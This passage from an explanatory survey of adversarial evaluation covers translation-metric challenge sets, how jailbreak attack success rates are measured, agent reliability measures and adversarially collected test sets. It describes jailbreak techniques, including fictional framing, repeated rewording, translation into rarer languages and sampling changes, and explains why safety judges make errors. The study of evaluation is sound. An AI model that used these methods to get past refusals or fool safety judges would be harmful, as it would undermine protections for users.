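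- The reference is "Emerging economies will remain weak."
- The paraphrase is "Emerging markets will remain weak."
- The near-copy is "Emerging economies won't remain weak."

A metric passes if it gives the paraphrase the higher score. Chen and Eger used twelve kinds of error, including wrong names, numbers and pronouns. They also proposed metrics of their own, which use a natural language inference model to check whether the reference and the translation entail each other. The table compares accuracy on the adversarial pairs with each metric's correlation with human ratings of individual translations in ordinary benchmarks:

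| Metric | Accuracy on adversarial pairs | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 32.9% | 0.380 |
| BERTScore | 65.3% | 0.620 |
| COMET | 67.4% | 0.676 |
| BLEURT | 74.8% | 0.708 |
| BARTScore (F-score version) | 78.4% | 0.593 |
| Inference metrics (two versions) | 85.0% and 86.6% | 0.451 and 0.439 |

BLEU does worse here than the 50% expected from guessing, as expected when the wrong text is always the closer copy. The established metrics were particularly bad at detecting wrong names, numbers and pronouns. The inference metrics did much better on those errors but were mostly near chance on fluency errors, such as subject-verb disagreement. When Chen and Eger combined the two kinds of metric, giving the inference metric 20% to 30% of the weight, results improved on average by 5% to 6% on ordinary benchmarks and by 14% to 16% on the adversarial pairs.

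The results depend heavily on how the pairs are built. Chen and Eger mention another study in which recent metrics mostly chose correctly more than 95% of the time, but that study compared each translation with a damaged copy of itself, so the error was the only difference. In their own test, a metric has to reject a close match in wording to choose correctly. Two real translation systems usually differ in wording as well as in errors, so the easier test probably makes metrics look more reliable than they are. But real comparisons rarely set wording against meaning as sharply as Chen and Eger's test does.

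### Metrics since 2025

Newer metrics use larger language models. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025) describes two main kinds, those that give a translation a single score and those that mark and classify its errors. The second kind would be more useful for a hard test because it could show what went wrong, but it isn't very accurate yet. According to *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), the best automatic systems at WMT in 2025 reached an F1 of only 9% to 13% when compared with human annotations character by character. Human annotators reached 47%, so people also often disagree about exactly where an error is.

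*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (2025) reports that large language models performed strongly at scoring whole systems, but that older metrics with access to a reference did better on individual passages. Scoring a whole system averages over many passages, which cancels out some of a metric's mistakes. A challenge set usually has few items, and the evaluator wants to know which ones failed, so accuracy on individual passages matters more.

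Some learned metrics also fail on outputs that no reader would accept. *Remedy-R* (2025) tested metrics on empty translations, copies of the source and text in the wrong language, and found that COMET-22 and MetricX-24 often gave implausible scores and sometimes rated nonsense or copied text highly. The paper reports much better results for its own metric, so an independent test would be useful. A simple program can detect empty or copied outputs before any metric scores them.

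Metrics can also disagree about whether a change is an improvement. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026) gave translation systems instructions about a text's audience and purpose. Scores from a language model judge rose, but chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts words, fell by 3.7 to 11.1 points, and the learned metric xCOMET fell slightly. The judge and the learned metric disagreed on 21% to 50% of informal texts such as social media posts, but on only about 10% of formal ones. The paper suggests that the learned metric penalised good informal translations, partly because the references were rather formal. A drop in such a metric may therefore reflect a change in style rather than an error.

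A judge's score can be misleading if developers have used the same judge to improve their system. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that some developers may have done this with the judges used in its own automatic ranking. The ranking combines several metrics to reduce such biases, but the paper still calls human evaluation "indispensable".

The references are another source of error. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) examines WMT campaigns in which experts marked errors in both the human references and the machine translations. A human reference ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024. Depending on the language pair and year, between 19% and 87% of the reference segments contained at least one error.

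Kim and colleagues deliberately damaged reference translations and measured how the scores of unchanged translations changed. They report that swapping names in the reference raised the chrF score in 98% of cases, by 43 points on average. The swap alone is hard to accept as the explanation, since a wrong name should make the reference less like the translation. The rise was also largest when the fewest names had changed. The altered references may have been closer to the translations for some other reason. If so, the paper's figures for learned metrics, whose scores rose in about a quarter of cases, are doubtful too.

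Their check on naturally occurring errors is easier to interpret. They took 288 English–German segments with one error-free human translation and scored that translation using a second one as the reference. chrF's correlation with human ratings was weakly positive (0.14) when the reference was also error-free, but negative (−0.16) when it contained errors. xCOMET's correlation fell from 0.32 to 0.25, but that of a related metric that uses no reference fell by the same amount, so the references probably weren't the cause.

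An evaluator can check whether a metric suits a particular challenge set by adding the relevant error to some good outputs, as Chen and Eger did. If the metric often scores the altered outputs above correct paraphrases, it can't be used to count that kind of failure, and people will have to check for it directly.

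## Repeated attempts and automatic judges

The best-known adversarial tests of chat models are jailbreaks, which try to get a model to comply with requests that its developer trained it to refuse. An evaluator starts with a list of goals, such as 50 harmful requests, and the attack disguises each request or changes the settings the model runs with. A judge then decides whether a response achieves the goal. The judge may be a person, a list of keywords or another language model.

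The attack success rate (ASR) is then usually the share of goals achieved, instead of the share of correct answers turned into errors, and it often allows several attempts at each goal:

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{J,K}=\frac{\#\{\text{goals } q:\ J(q,r)=1\ \text{for at least one of its } K \text{ responses } r\}}{\#\{\text{goals}\}},$$

where *J* is the judge and *K* the number of attempts. Suppose an evaluator makes 20 attempts at each of 50 goals, and the judge marks 30 of the 1,000 responses as successes. If those 30 responses cover 25 different goals, the ASR is 50%, although only 3% of the responses succeeded.

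### When two rates are comparable

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that comparing two attack success rates means comparing two estimands, the quantities that the rates are meant to estimate. The comparison is sound when the estimands are worth comparing, which they call conceptual coherence, and each rate is a valid measurement of its estimand.

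They illustrate the first condition with a medical trial. If 65% of patients on a new drug survive for two years and 40% on the old drug survive for three, the difference doesn't show that the new drug is better. Adding patients would make both figures more precise without making them comparable. To say what an ASR estimates, an evaluator has to specify what counts as success, which population of goals the test represents, and what the attacker may do, including how many attempts it gets.

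The choice of goals can cause problems under both conditions. Researchers often compare ASRs between categories such as crime and adult content, but models may answer the requests in one category more readily. Some requests are also not harmful. Chu and colleagues reported that jailbreaks succeeded most often on political activities, despite OpenAI's explicit ban. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests in that category against OpenAI's policy. They found that complying with one would clearly break the policy, complying with two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. Several requests only asked whether the model was able to do something.

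### The effect of more attempts

If each attempt at a goal has the same chance *p* of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

With *p* = 0.01, the chance grows quickly:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 90 | 60% |
| 392 | 98% |

The last row comes from a published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticise. One attack, which varied the model's sampling settings, had an ASR of 89% on a Llama 2 model, while another, which searched for text to add to the request, had 31%. But the first attack was scored on the best of 392 responses to each request, and the second on only one. The second might still be worse with equal numbers of attempts, but we can't tell from these two figures.

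The formula applies to a single goal, and applying it to the average success rate over all goals can give very wrong results. Suppose two models each comply with 20% of harmful requests on the first attempt. The first always complies with the same 20 requests out of 100 and never with the others, so its ASR stays at 20% however often the attacker tries. The second has a 20% chance of complying with any request on each attempt, so its ASR is almost 100% after 49 attempts.

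Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this in two Llama 2 models. They collected 49 responses to each of 100 requests under each of 49 sampling settings. The single-attempt ASR stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random a model's word choices are). The best-of-49 ASR rose with temperature because many requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

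A fair baseline for a jailbreak with many attempts is therefore the unaltered request, repeated the same number of times. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each at a high temperature and got an ASR of 83%. The best of 17 jailbreaks in the study by Chu and colleagues reached 88% on that model, and many of the others were below 60%. The two experiments used different judges, so the five-point gap means little. The 83% may also be too high, since wrongly scoring one of a request's 50 responses as a success was enough to count the whole request as one.

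A change in the number of attempts can even reverse a ranking. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, published in October, tested eight attacks on three small open models with 50 harmful requests. Two of the attacks, one that sets the request in a fictional scene and one that repeatedly rewords it, changed places on the model Vicuna:

| | Fictional scene | Rewording |
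|---|---|---|
| Original set-up | 32% (one response) | 64% (five searches of up to five rounds) |
| Revised set-up | 66% (five responses) | 16% (one search of up to five rounds) |

The revised set-up limited both attacks to five responses per request. But it also cut rewording's starting points from five to one, so the experiment can't show how much of the reversal came from the number of responses. The study was small, with each request accounting for 2 percentage points, and Nguyen and colleagues neither repeated the full experiment nor tested the differences for statistical significance.

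Attacks that use the same number of responses can still differ in effort, because some run a second model to write prompts or do heavy computation before sending anything. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting this extra computation and plotting success against the number of attempts, which would show whether one attack is better throughout or only at a particular number of attempts.

### Which attempts count as "the" attack

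Even with a fixed number of attempts, researchers combine the results in different ways. Suppose an attacker tries three prompt templates on each of ten goals. The first template works on four goals, the other two work on three each, and the three together cover eight goals.

| Definition of ASR | Result |
|---|---|
| Average over the templates | 33% |
| Best single template | 40% |
| At least one template works | 80% |

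Chouldechova and colleagues report that published studies have used "Top-1 ASR" for both the second and the third of these figures. If the attacker chose the best template by its results on the same ten goals, the 40% also slightly overstates how well that template works in general. Testing it on new goals would give a fairer estimate.

### Success in every attempt

Researchers who test agents (language models that carry out tasks with tools such as databases and web browsers) report two measures of success over repeated attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, which matters for an attacker who may need only one success. Pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed, which matters for someone who relies on a system to process refunds and needs it to work every time. An agent with an 80% chance of success on each independent attempt has a pass@8 above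 99.9% and a pass^8 of about 17%.

When the task is to refuse, a jailbreak with *K* attempts fails only if the model refuses all *K* times, so the attack success rate (ASR) is one minus the model's all-of-*K* refusal rate. A model that refuses 99% of the time has only about a 40% chance of refusing 90 times in a row.

Evaluators can estimate both measures from *n* recorded runs with *c* successes. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the first estimate and *AgentWorld* (2026) the second:

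$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k}=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},\qquad \widehat{\text{pass}^k}=\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

Each counts how many of the possible groups of *k* runs meet the condition. *AgentWorld* gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 runs, with an estimated pass^8 of 1/45, or 2.2%, and presents this as the chance that eight users in a row will all have a good experience. Ten runs are too few to support such an exact figure, since the estimate would have been 20% with nine successes and 100% with ten. The estimate is right on average over many repetitions of the test, but for a single task it is very unstable unless *n* is much larger than *k*.

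Again, the average success rate alone isn't enough to calculate either measure. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows that when the chance of success varies, for instance because some tasks are harder, pass^k is at least as high as the average rate raised to the power *k*. If an agent always succeeds on half of its tasks and never on the rest, its average success rate and pass^3 are both 50%, whereas 50% cubed is 12.5%. To distinguish such cases, *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks by whether an agent solves them in every run, some runs or none.

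Recent agents often succeed on some runs and fail on others. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, scores were two to three times lower when all three attempts had to succeed than when one was enough. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on multi-stage data analysis, and in one group of tasks, 11 of 13 agents never got all the decisions in a task right three times in a row. In another group, GPT-6 Astra had the same pass^3 (all three attempts succeed) as pass@3 (at least one succeeds), so its three attempts at each task either all succeeded or all failed.

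When the judge gives partial scores, both measures also depend on the pass mark. *Claw-Eval* (2026) set it at 0.75 and then tried others. Marks from 0.70 to 0.80 gave nearly the same pass^3 ranking of agents (a rank correlation of at least 0.89), but at 0.90 the correlation fell to 0.74.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, wanted a measure of consistency that doesn't depend on how often an agent succeeds. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task and computed

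$$C_{\text{out}}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat p_t-1)^2,$$

where *T* is the number of tasks and *p̂*ₜ the share of successful runs on task *t*. Five successes in five runs score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. No successes also score 1, since the agent failed every time. As with the invariance rate, a useless system can therefore get a perfect score. Five runs also flatter inconsistent agents slightly, because an agent that succeeds at random half the time averages 0.2 instead of 0.

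Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models, and larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones. Some of the smaller models' consistency may come from reliably failing hard tasks. Rabanser and colleagues also built an overall reliability score from consistency, robustness to changed conditions, and how well the agents' confidence matched their results. Over 24 months, this score rose only slightly, while accuracy improved much more. The score rose moderately on 26 customer-service tasks and barely on 165 general-assistant tasks. These results cover only two benchmarks, with one tool set-up for each, and no adversarial attacks. An agent that will face attackers as well as ordinary users needs both reliability tests and adversarial tests.

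### How judge errors change the rate

Even with a sensible definition of success and the right number of attempts, an ASR is only as good as its judge. Let α be the true success rate. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it labels as successes, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that it labels as successes. With one response per goal, the expected ASR is

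$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}]=\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that are equally easy to attack but appear to differ. The error rates below follow from their figures.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Judge's TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Judge's FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
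| Expected ASR | 46% | 60% |

Of 100 responses from System B, 50 are real successes and 50 are real failures. The judge identifies 45 of the successes but also mislabels 15 of the failures as successes, giving 60 apparent successes. It is equally accurate on both systems, but it misses more successes on A and raises more false alarms on B. Reporting only the judge's accuracy would hide this difference.

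This can happen with real systems. According to a study cited by Chouldechova and colleagues, judges often mistook one kind of safe response for a harmful one, and Claude 2.1 gave such responses far more often than other models did. In the same study, a rule-based judge put the ASR at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a model judge put it at 64% and 36%, so Claude Haiku looked safer under the first judge and Claude 3.5 Sonnet under the second.

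Nguyen and colleagues judged the success of attacks in three ways: keyword matching, which counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success; a classifier trained on human preferences; and the language model Qwen3, which rated how specific and convincing a response was. The results differed most for attacks that translate requests into less widely used languages. Over 150 combinations of request and model, these attacks scored 96.0% with keyword matching, 62.7% with the classifier and 2.7% with Qwen3. They ranked first of eight with the first two judges and last with the third.

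The responses help explain the gap. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of them from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. A translation contains no refusal, but it doesn't help anyone do harm. Qwen3 wasn't consistently stricter, because it scored the fictional-scene attack at 37.3% and the classifier scored it at 0%. Qwen3's scores are not a reliable reference either, because nobody had checked its accuracy on this task and some of the attacks used the same model to write or select their prompts.

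*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a larger study, collected about 6,600 responses that models produced under five kinds of attack and had people rate how far each complied with the harmful request. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four published safety judges averaged only slightly better than chance.

The finding is less damning than it sounds because the researchers, to save money, labelled only responses that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. This left out plain refusals, which make up the majority of responses in most tests and are usually easy to recognise. The result shows that judges struggle to tell real successes from convincing false ones, which matters a great deal for an attack that searches for responses a judge will accept.

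Adding more judges may not help. On some kinds of request, the judges in this study were nearly unanimous but disagreed with the human labels. When all the other judges were wrong about a response, the remaining one was much more likely than usual to be wrong too.

### Correcting for the judge

If an evaluator knows the judge's error rates, the formula for the expected ASR can be turned round:

$$\hat\alpha=\frac{\mathrm{ASR}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}.$$

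This gives (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 = 50% for System A and (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 = 50% for System B. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the same bias affects win rates, which come from a judge picking the better of two answers.

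Lee and colleagues show that when a judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30, the uncorrected ASR is too high if the true rate is below 75% and too low if it is above 75%. With this judge, a model that resists every attack would appear to have an ASR of 30%.

False positives matter most when real successes are rare, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows for content moderation. If 2% of attacks succeed and the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05, the expected ASR is 6.7%, more than three times the true rate. Raising the TPR to 1 would change the expected ASR only to 6.9%, while reducing the FPR to 0.01 would lower it to 2.8%. A developer testing a well-defended model should therefore put most of its effort into reducing false positives.

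Someone who only needs to check that a model's failure rate stays below a limit can convert the limit instead of the score. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) does this with the same formula. With a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30, a limit of 5% real failures becomes a limit of 33% judged failures.

To estimate the error rates, people label a sample of responses that the judge has also labelled. The evaluator estimates TPR from the real successes and FPR from the real failures, so the sample needs enough of both, but their proportions don't have to match those in the test. Small samples leave a lot of uncertainty. By the variance formula in Lee and colleagues, with 100 labelled examples of each kind, a corrected estimate of 50% for the judge on System B would be uncertain by about 9 points either way, even with unlimited judged responses.

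Correcting the measured rate for judge error means dividing by the judge's true positive rate minus its false positive rate (TPR − FPR). This magnifies any error in the measured rate, and does so much more when the judge is weak. When the difference is 0.60, an error of 1 percentage point becomes 1.7 points. When it is 0.10, the same error becomes 10 points. If the judge is no better than chance, the correction is impossible.

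The labelled sample must also come from the system and attack under test. If an evaluator used the judge's error rates on System B to correct the 46% measured on System A, the result would be (0.46 − 0.30)/0.60, or about 27%. That is much further from the true 50% than the uncorrected figure. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each system and each kind of attack.

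*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction, which multiplies the ASR by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are really harmful. An ASR of 80% with a precision of 25% becomes 20%. In one of its comparisons, this correction moved the attack that generates the most responses from the highest ASR to the lowest. The method removes false alarms but doesn't add back the successes that the judge missed. Precision also falls when real successes are rarer, so the precision measured in one test can't be reused in another with a different true rate.

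### Judge errors over many attempts

Repeated attempts give the attack more chances to succeed, but they also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags each harmless response with independent probability *f*, the chance that it flags at least one of *K* harmless responses is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*K*. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that with *f* = 1% and 50 attempts, a model that never gives a harmful response would still have an ASR of about 39.5%. A judge that is 99% reliable on single responses may therefore be useless for a best-of-50 test.

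Their last experiment faced this uncertainty too. They sent 50 unaltered requests to a Llama 2 model 100 times each, at the default temperature of a common program for running models. With one response per request, all three judges had given the model an ASR of 0%. With 100 responses per request, the ASR was 100% by keyword matching, 80% by the classifier and 50% by Qwen3.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that safety training may make harmful responses unlikely without ruling them out. But a false positive rate of only 0.7% per response would produce an ASR of 50% even if every response were harmless. One of the researchers read the responses and found at least one real success for about 42% of the requests. This is the best evidence against false positives as the explanation, though the researchers call it an informal estimate based on subjective judgement.

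An evaluator who checks the judge on whole goals instead of single responses doesn't have to choose between these explanations. For each goal in a sample, people read the flagged responses and record whether any is a real success. They also read some of the responses to goals where the judge flagged nothing, to find out how many successes it missed. The resulting TPR and FPR apply to goals after *K* attempts, so the correction above still works, but only for that value of *K*.

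## Test sets built from a model's own errors

People who test jailbreaks search for inputs that make a model fail and report how often they find one. Other researchers save such inputs as a test set. In adversarial data collection, people or programs produce candidate items, a target model answers them, and the researchers keep the ones it gets wrong.

### Adversarial NLI and the validated model error rate

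Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, collected natural language inference items in three rounds. Each round had the same steps:

1. A writer receives a passage and a label, such as "contradiction", and writes a hypothesis that fits the label.
2. The target model answers at once, and the writer sees its probabilities. If the model is right, the writer tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones.
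3. If the model is wrong, two other people check the label, and a third breaks any tie.
4. The confirmed errors supply the test set. The researchers then train a stronger target, partly on the new data, and start the next round.

One passage explained that melee weapons are for hand-to-hand combat, unlike ranged weapons. A writer who had to contradict the passage wrote "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat", and the model labeled the pair "entailment".

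The procedure produces a test set and also a measure of the target itself, the validated model error rate:

$$\text{validated model error rate}=\frac{\#\{\text{attempts that fool the model and that other people confirm}\}}{\#\{\text{attempts}\}}.$$

| Round | Target | Apparent errors | Confirmed errors | Average tries per passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 29.68% | 18.33% | 3.4 |
| 2 | Several RoBERTa models | 16.59% | 8.07% | 6.4 |
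| 3 | Several RoBERTa models, retrained | 17.47% | 8.60% | 6.4 |

Confirming apparent errors became more important as the target models improved, because the share that went unconfirmed rose from about 38% in round 1 to about half in the later rounds.

Nie and colleagues treat a lower error rate as a sign of a better model if the writers are equally good and the passages equally difficult. Those conditions did not quite hold, because pay and the limit on tries both rose after round 1, and round 3 added news, fiction and other kinds of text. On Wikipedia passages alone, the confirmed error rate in round 3 was 6.92%.

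In *Dynabench*, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) turned the method into a public website where anyone could try to fool a model. They report validated error rates of 33.24% for inference, 33.74% for question answering, 35.00% for sentiment and 43.90% for hate speech, and warn that the tasks are not necessarily comparable. The inference figure is hard to reconcile with Adversarial NLI, which supplied 169,265 of the 170,294 items listed for that task and had an overall confirmed error rate of 9.52%. Even if every newer item were a confirmed error, the total would be only about 10%, so the 33.24% may describe just the newest round.

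### Why the target scores below its equals

Suppose Models A and B each answer 800 of 1,000 items correctly, and their errors are independent. If an evaluator builds a test set from the 200 items that A gets wrong, A scores 0% on it. B scores about 80%, because its errors don't depend on A's. If the evaluator had used B's errors instead, the scores would have been reversed.

In general, if *E*ₐ and *E*ᵦ are the sets of items that A and B get wrong,

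$$\text{B's score on A's failures}=1-\frac{\#(E_A\cap E_B)}{\#E_A}.$$

The score therefore measures how few of A's errors B shares. Two more invented models show what this does to a ranking:

| Model | Right on all 1,000 items | Errors shared with A | Score on A's 200 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the target | 800 | 200 | 0% |
| B, independent errors | 800 | 40 | 80% |
| C, independent errors | 700 | 60 | 70% |
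| D, errors similar to A's | 900 | 90 | 55% |

C beats D by 15 points, although D gets 200 more items right.

In each round of Adversarial NLI, the model that the writers had targeted scored lower than the other model. With the same training data, BERT scored 86.7% on MNLI and RoBERTa 90.8%. On the round 1 test set, which was built against that BERT model, BERT scored 0% and RoBERTa 47.6%. The later rounds targeted RoBERTa. It scored 19.3% on round 2, while a BERT model trained on the round 1 data scored 32.6%. On round 3, the target scored 20.4% and a comparable BERT model 33.4%. BERT ranked higher in these rounds because the writers had selected items that RoBERTa got wrong, not because BERT had mastered them, since random guessing would score about 33%.

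### Neither necessary nor sufficient

In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) argue that collecting a model's failures is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark.

Selecting items that the target model gets wrong is not sufficient, because difficulty doesn't guarantee that the items represent the task. Selection removes whatever the target already handles. If the target handles negation well, few negation items will remain, and a later model that handles negation badly will lose few points. Developers could then top the ranking with a model that, like Model C, is different from the target but no better. Bowman and Dahl suggest that developers could even do this deliberately by avoiding all the text used to pre-train the target.

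They also consider it unnecessary to build test sets from a model's own errors, because researchers can address the faults of ordinary benchmarks directly. Researchers can cover the full range of language in a domain, check the labels thoroughly and collect enough items to detect small improvements. By their own optimistic estimate, however, 500,000 inference items with ten labels each would cost over $1 million.

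In his talk *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, Bowman adds that the absolute score is meaningless too. Anyone, even a fluent speaker, would score 0% on a test made up of their own mistakes.

Selecting the items a model appears to get wrong also raises the proportion of wrong labels. Suppose 3% of the labels in a two-label test of 1,000 items are wrong, and the target model actually answers 95% of the items correctly. It makes about 48 real errors on the correctly labelled items, but the scoring program also marks about 28 of its correct answers as wrong because those items are mislabelled. Wrong labels account for about 37% of its apparent failures.

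Audits of recent benchmarks provide similar evidence. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) found that removing flawed tasks raised the average model score on all five benchmarks with per-task results. For *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, the developers reviewed the 20 questions that the fewest models answered correctly and 20 that every model answered correctly. They withheld 21 of these 40 from scoring, 19 for revision and 2 for removal.

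Having other people confirm the labels can largely solve this problem. An expert who read 500 items from each round of Adversarial NLI found that only 3% to 4% were ambiguous or had a debatable label. But Bowman warns that common collection interfaces can bias judgement calls against the target model. If two labels are defensible, the item counts as an error only if the writer prefers the one the model didn't choose.

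*Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (2024) proposes a further check, which uses item response theory to find questions that are unambiguous and suited to human skills but difficult for models. Item response theory is a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question and the skill of each person or model from the pattern of right and wrong answers.

### Experiments with 18 adversary models

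*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) measures how the choice of target affects a ranking, using AFLite, a program that filters an existing dataset. The target, which the paper calls the adversary, turns each item into a list of numbers. AFLite then trains many simple classifiers on these numbers, each with a random part of the training data, and uses them to predict the labels of the other items. It removes the items that most classifiers get right and repeats the process until it finds few more to remove.

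Phang and colleagues ran the filter on four datasets, using each of 18 models as the adversary, and then tested all 18 models on each filtered dataset. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set. After filtering with the strongest adversary, none scored above 45%.

On MNLI and SNLI, the models all scored between about 35% and 45% against strong adversaries, and their ranking depended heavily on the adversary. On two commonsense datasets, better models still tended to rank higher, but the exact ranking varied. When the evaluated model and the adversary came from the same pre-trained model, the evaluated model usually fell several places and never rose.

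Some of the instability is noise. Phang and colleagues point out that if a filter leaves only items that no model can answer, all the models are guessing. The four best models were also within 0.6 points of one another on the full MNLI set, so a change in their ranking means little. Noise doesn't explain why models fell so consistently on the test sets they had been used to filter.

Stronger adversaries also left more items on which the original five annotators had disagreed. The ranking of models then depends on those items. Phang and colleagues think such items could still be valuable if evaluators scored models against the whole distribution of human labels instead of a majority vote.

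In the version published a year later, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2022) added items altered by TextFooler. They report that filtering, alteration and human writing can all make a test harder, but that model rankings can be unstable and very sensitive to the adversary. *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (2025) shows that the bias can be deliberate. Its edits to benchmark items lowered one chosen model's score and left other models' scores intact, even within the same family.

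There is less evidence on human-written items. Phang and colleagues used Adversarial NLI and AdversarialQA, a set of questions that people wrote to fool BiDAF, BERT or RoBERTa. Items written to fool stronger models were generally harder for every model, and RoBERTa again did worse than chance on the inference rounds written against it. But only two of the targeted models were among the 18 tested, so Phang and colleagues draw no firm conclusion.

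Filtering can leave a ranking almost unchanged. *MMGist* (2026), a benchmark of questions about images, cut a pool of 23,250 items to 7,262 by removing items that had shortcuts or had become too easy. The average score of 27 models fell by 20.3 points, but the rank correlation between the filtered set and the full pool was 0.98. The full pool includes the retained items, which pushes the correlation up. Still, the comparison suggests that removing easy items disturbs a ranking less than selecting one model's errors.

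### The case for adversarial collection

Kiela and colleagues observe that benchmarks become less useful over time. Models reached human-level performance on GLUE within about a year, yet they still failed on simple examples. Writing new items to fool the best current model lets a benchmark keep up with progress, and a model can't have trained on items that nobody had written yet. Kiela and colleagues also consider worst-case performance more interesting than average performance, since people will rely on these systems in critical settings.

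Some researchers value human writers because people can look for weaknesses that no program is designed to find. The writers for Adversarial NLI had no special expertise, but they adapted to the target models. They used numbers and dates less in round 3 than in round 1, and relied more on word meanings and wordplay. Four years after the dataset appeared, the best model in Gupta and colleagues' results still got only about half of the round 3 items right. The items cost about $1.00 each, compared with $0.50 to $0.64 for the older inference datasets, but they may be good value because they have stayed difficult.

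On the bias against the target, Kiela and colleagues recommend using several different models. The benefit depends on how the evaluator combines them. Suppose each of *k* models is right on 80% of items, with independent errors, and each attempt faces one of them at random. A target fails all the items collected against it and gets 80% of the others right, so its score is

$$0.8\left(1-\frac1k\right).$$

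Each target scores 40% when there are two targets and 72% when there are ten, while an outside model scores 80%. If the evaluator keeps only the items that every target fails, every target scores 0%. The targets also need to differ from one another. Rounds 2 and 3 of Adversarial NLI used several RoBERTa models, and RoBERTa still scored only about 20%. For the fourth round, Dynabench combined two architectures.

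Developers of current benchmarks also use several models to select tasks. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) began with 599 candidate tasks, which were too easy to separate frontier models. Its developers kept the ten groups of tasks with the lowest average scores from Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Choosing whole groups instead of single failures probably weakens the bias, but a model that wasn't used in the selection may still have an advantage over these three.

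Selection can also favour the models it relies on. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a medical safety test, kept harmful questions that at least two of five model families had refused, which could make those families look safer. Its developers therefore compared 15 models from the five families with three from other families. Developers of other benchmarks could run the same check.

Kiela and colleagues accept that writers cannot target models that do not exist yet, and that writers may concentrate on the newest weakness while models lose the ability to handle old ones. They advise testing on every round, on good static test sets and preferably on naturally occurring text. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) made this easier by introducing a service that runs submitted models itself, so old and new models can be tested on the same data.

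*A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) proves that when data collection and training simply alternate, performance improves at first but can stall after only three rounds. A more complicated hierarchical design guarantees more progress. Dynabench's defenders are more optimistic and expect repeated rounds to remove a model's biases eventually.

### Which claims the scores support

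Bowman and Dahl still see a use for adversarial competitions, in which people try to fool several systems and compare how hard each one is to fool. In the example with Models A and B, an evaluator who gave both models all 1,000 items would find a 20% error rate for each. The bias comes from discarding the items that A got right.

| Measure | What it supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
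| Another model's score on the target's failures | How many of the target's errors it shares | Which of the two is better |
| Validated model error rate | How often these writers can fool this model under these rules | How often the model fails on ordinary inputs |
| The same rate for several models, with the same writers and rules | Which model is easiest for those writers to fool | Comparison with a model that faced other writers |
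| Tries or time per confirmed error | How much work it takes to find a failure | How often a user will meet one |

When a company saves its model's failures and tests the next version on them, the score could rise from 0% to 80% even if the new version is no better overall and only makes different errors. The company also needs to check how many items the new version gets wrong that the old one got right.

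### Automated searches for failures

Programs can now write the items as well. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeLLM*, start from questions in an existing benchmark. A language model with web search and a Python interpreter writes new questions and checks the reference answers. Sometimes it looks for unexplored topics, and sometimes it makes small changes to an earlier question. To choose which earlier question *v* to build on, the program computes

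$$\hat p(v)+\beta\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(u)}{N(v)}},$$

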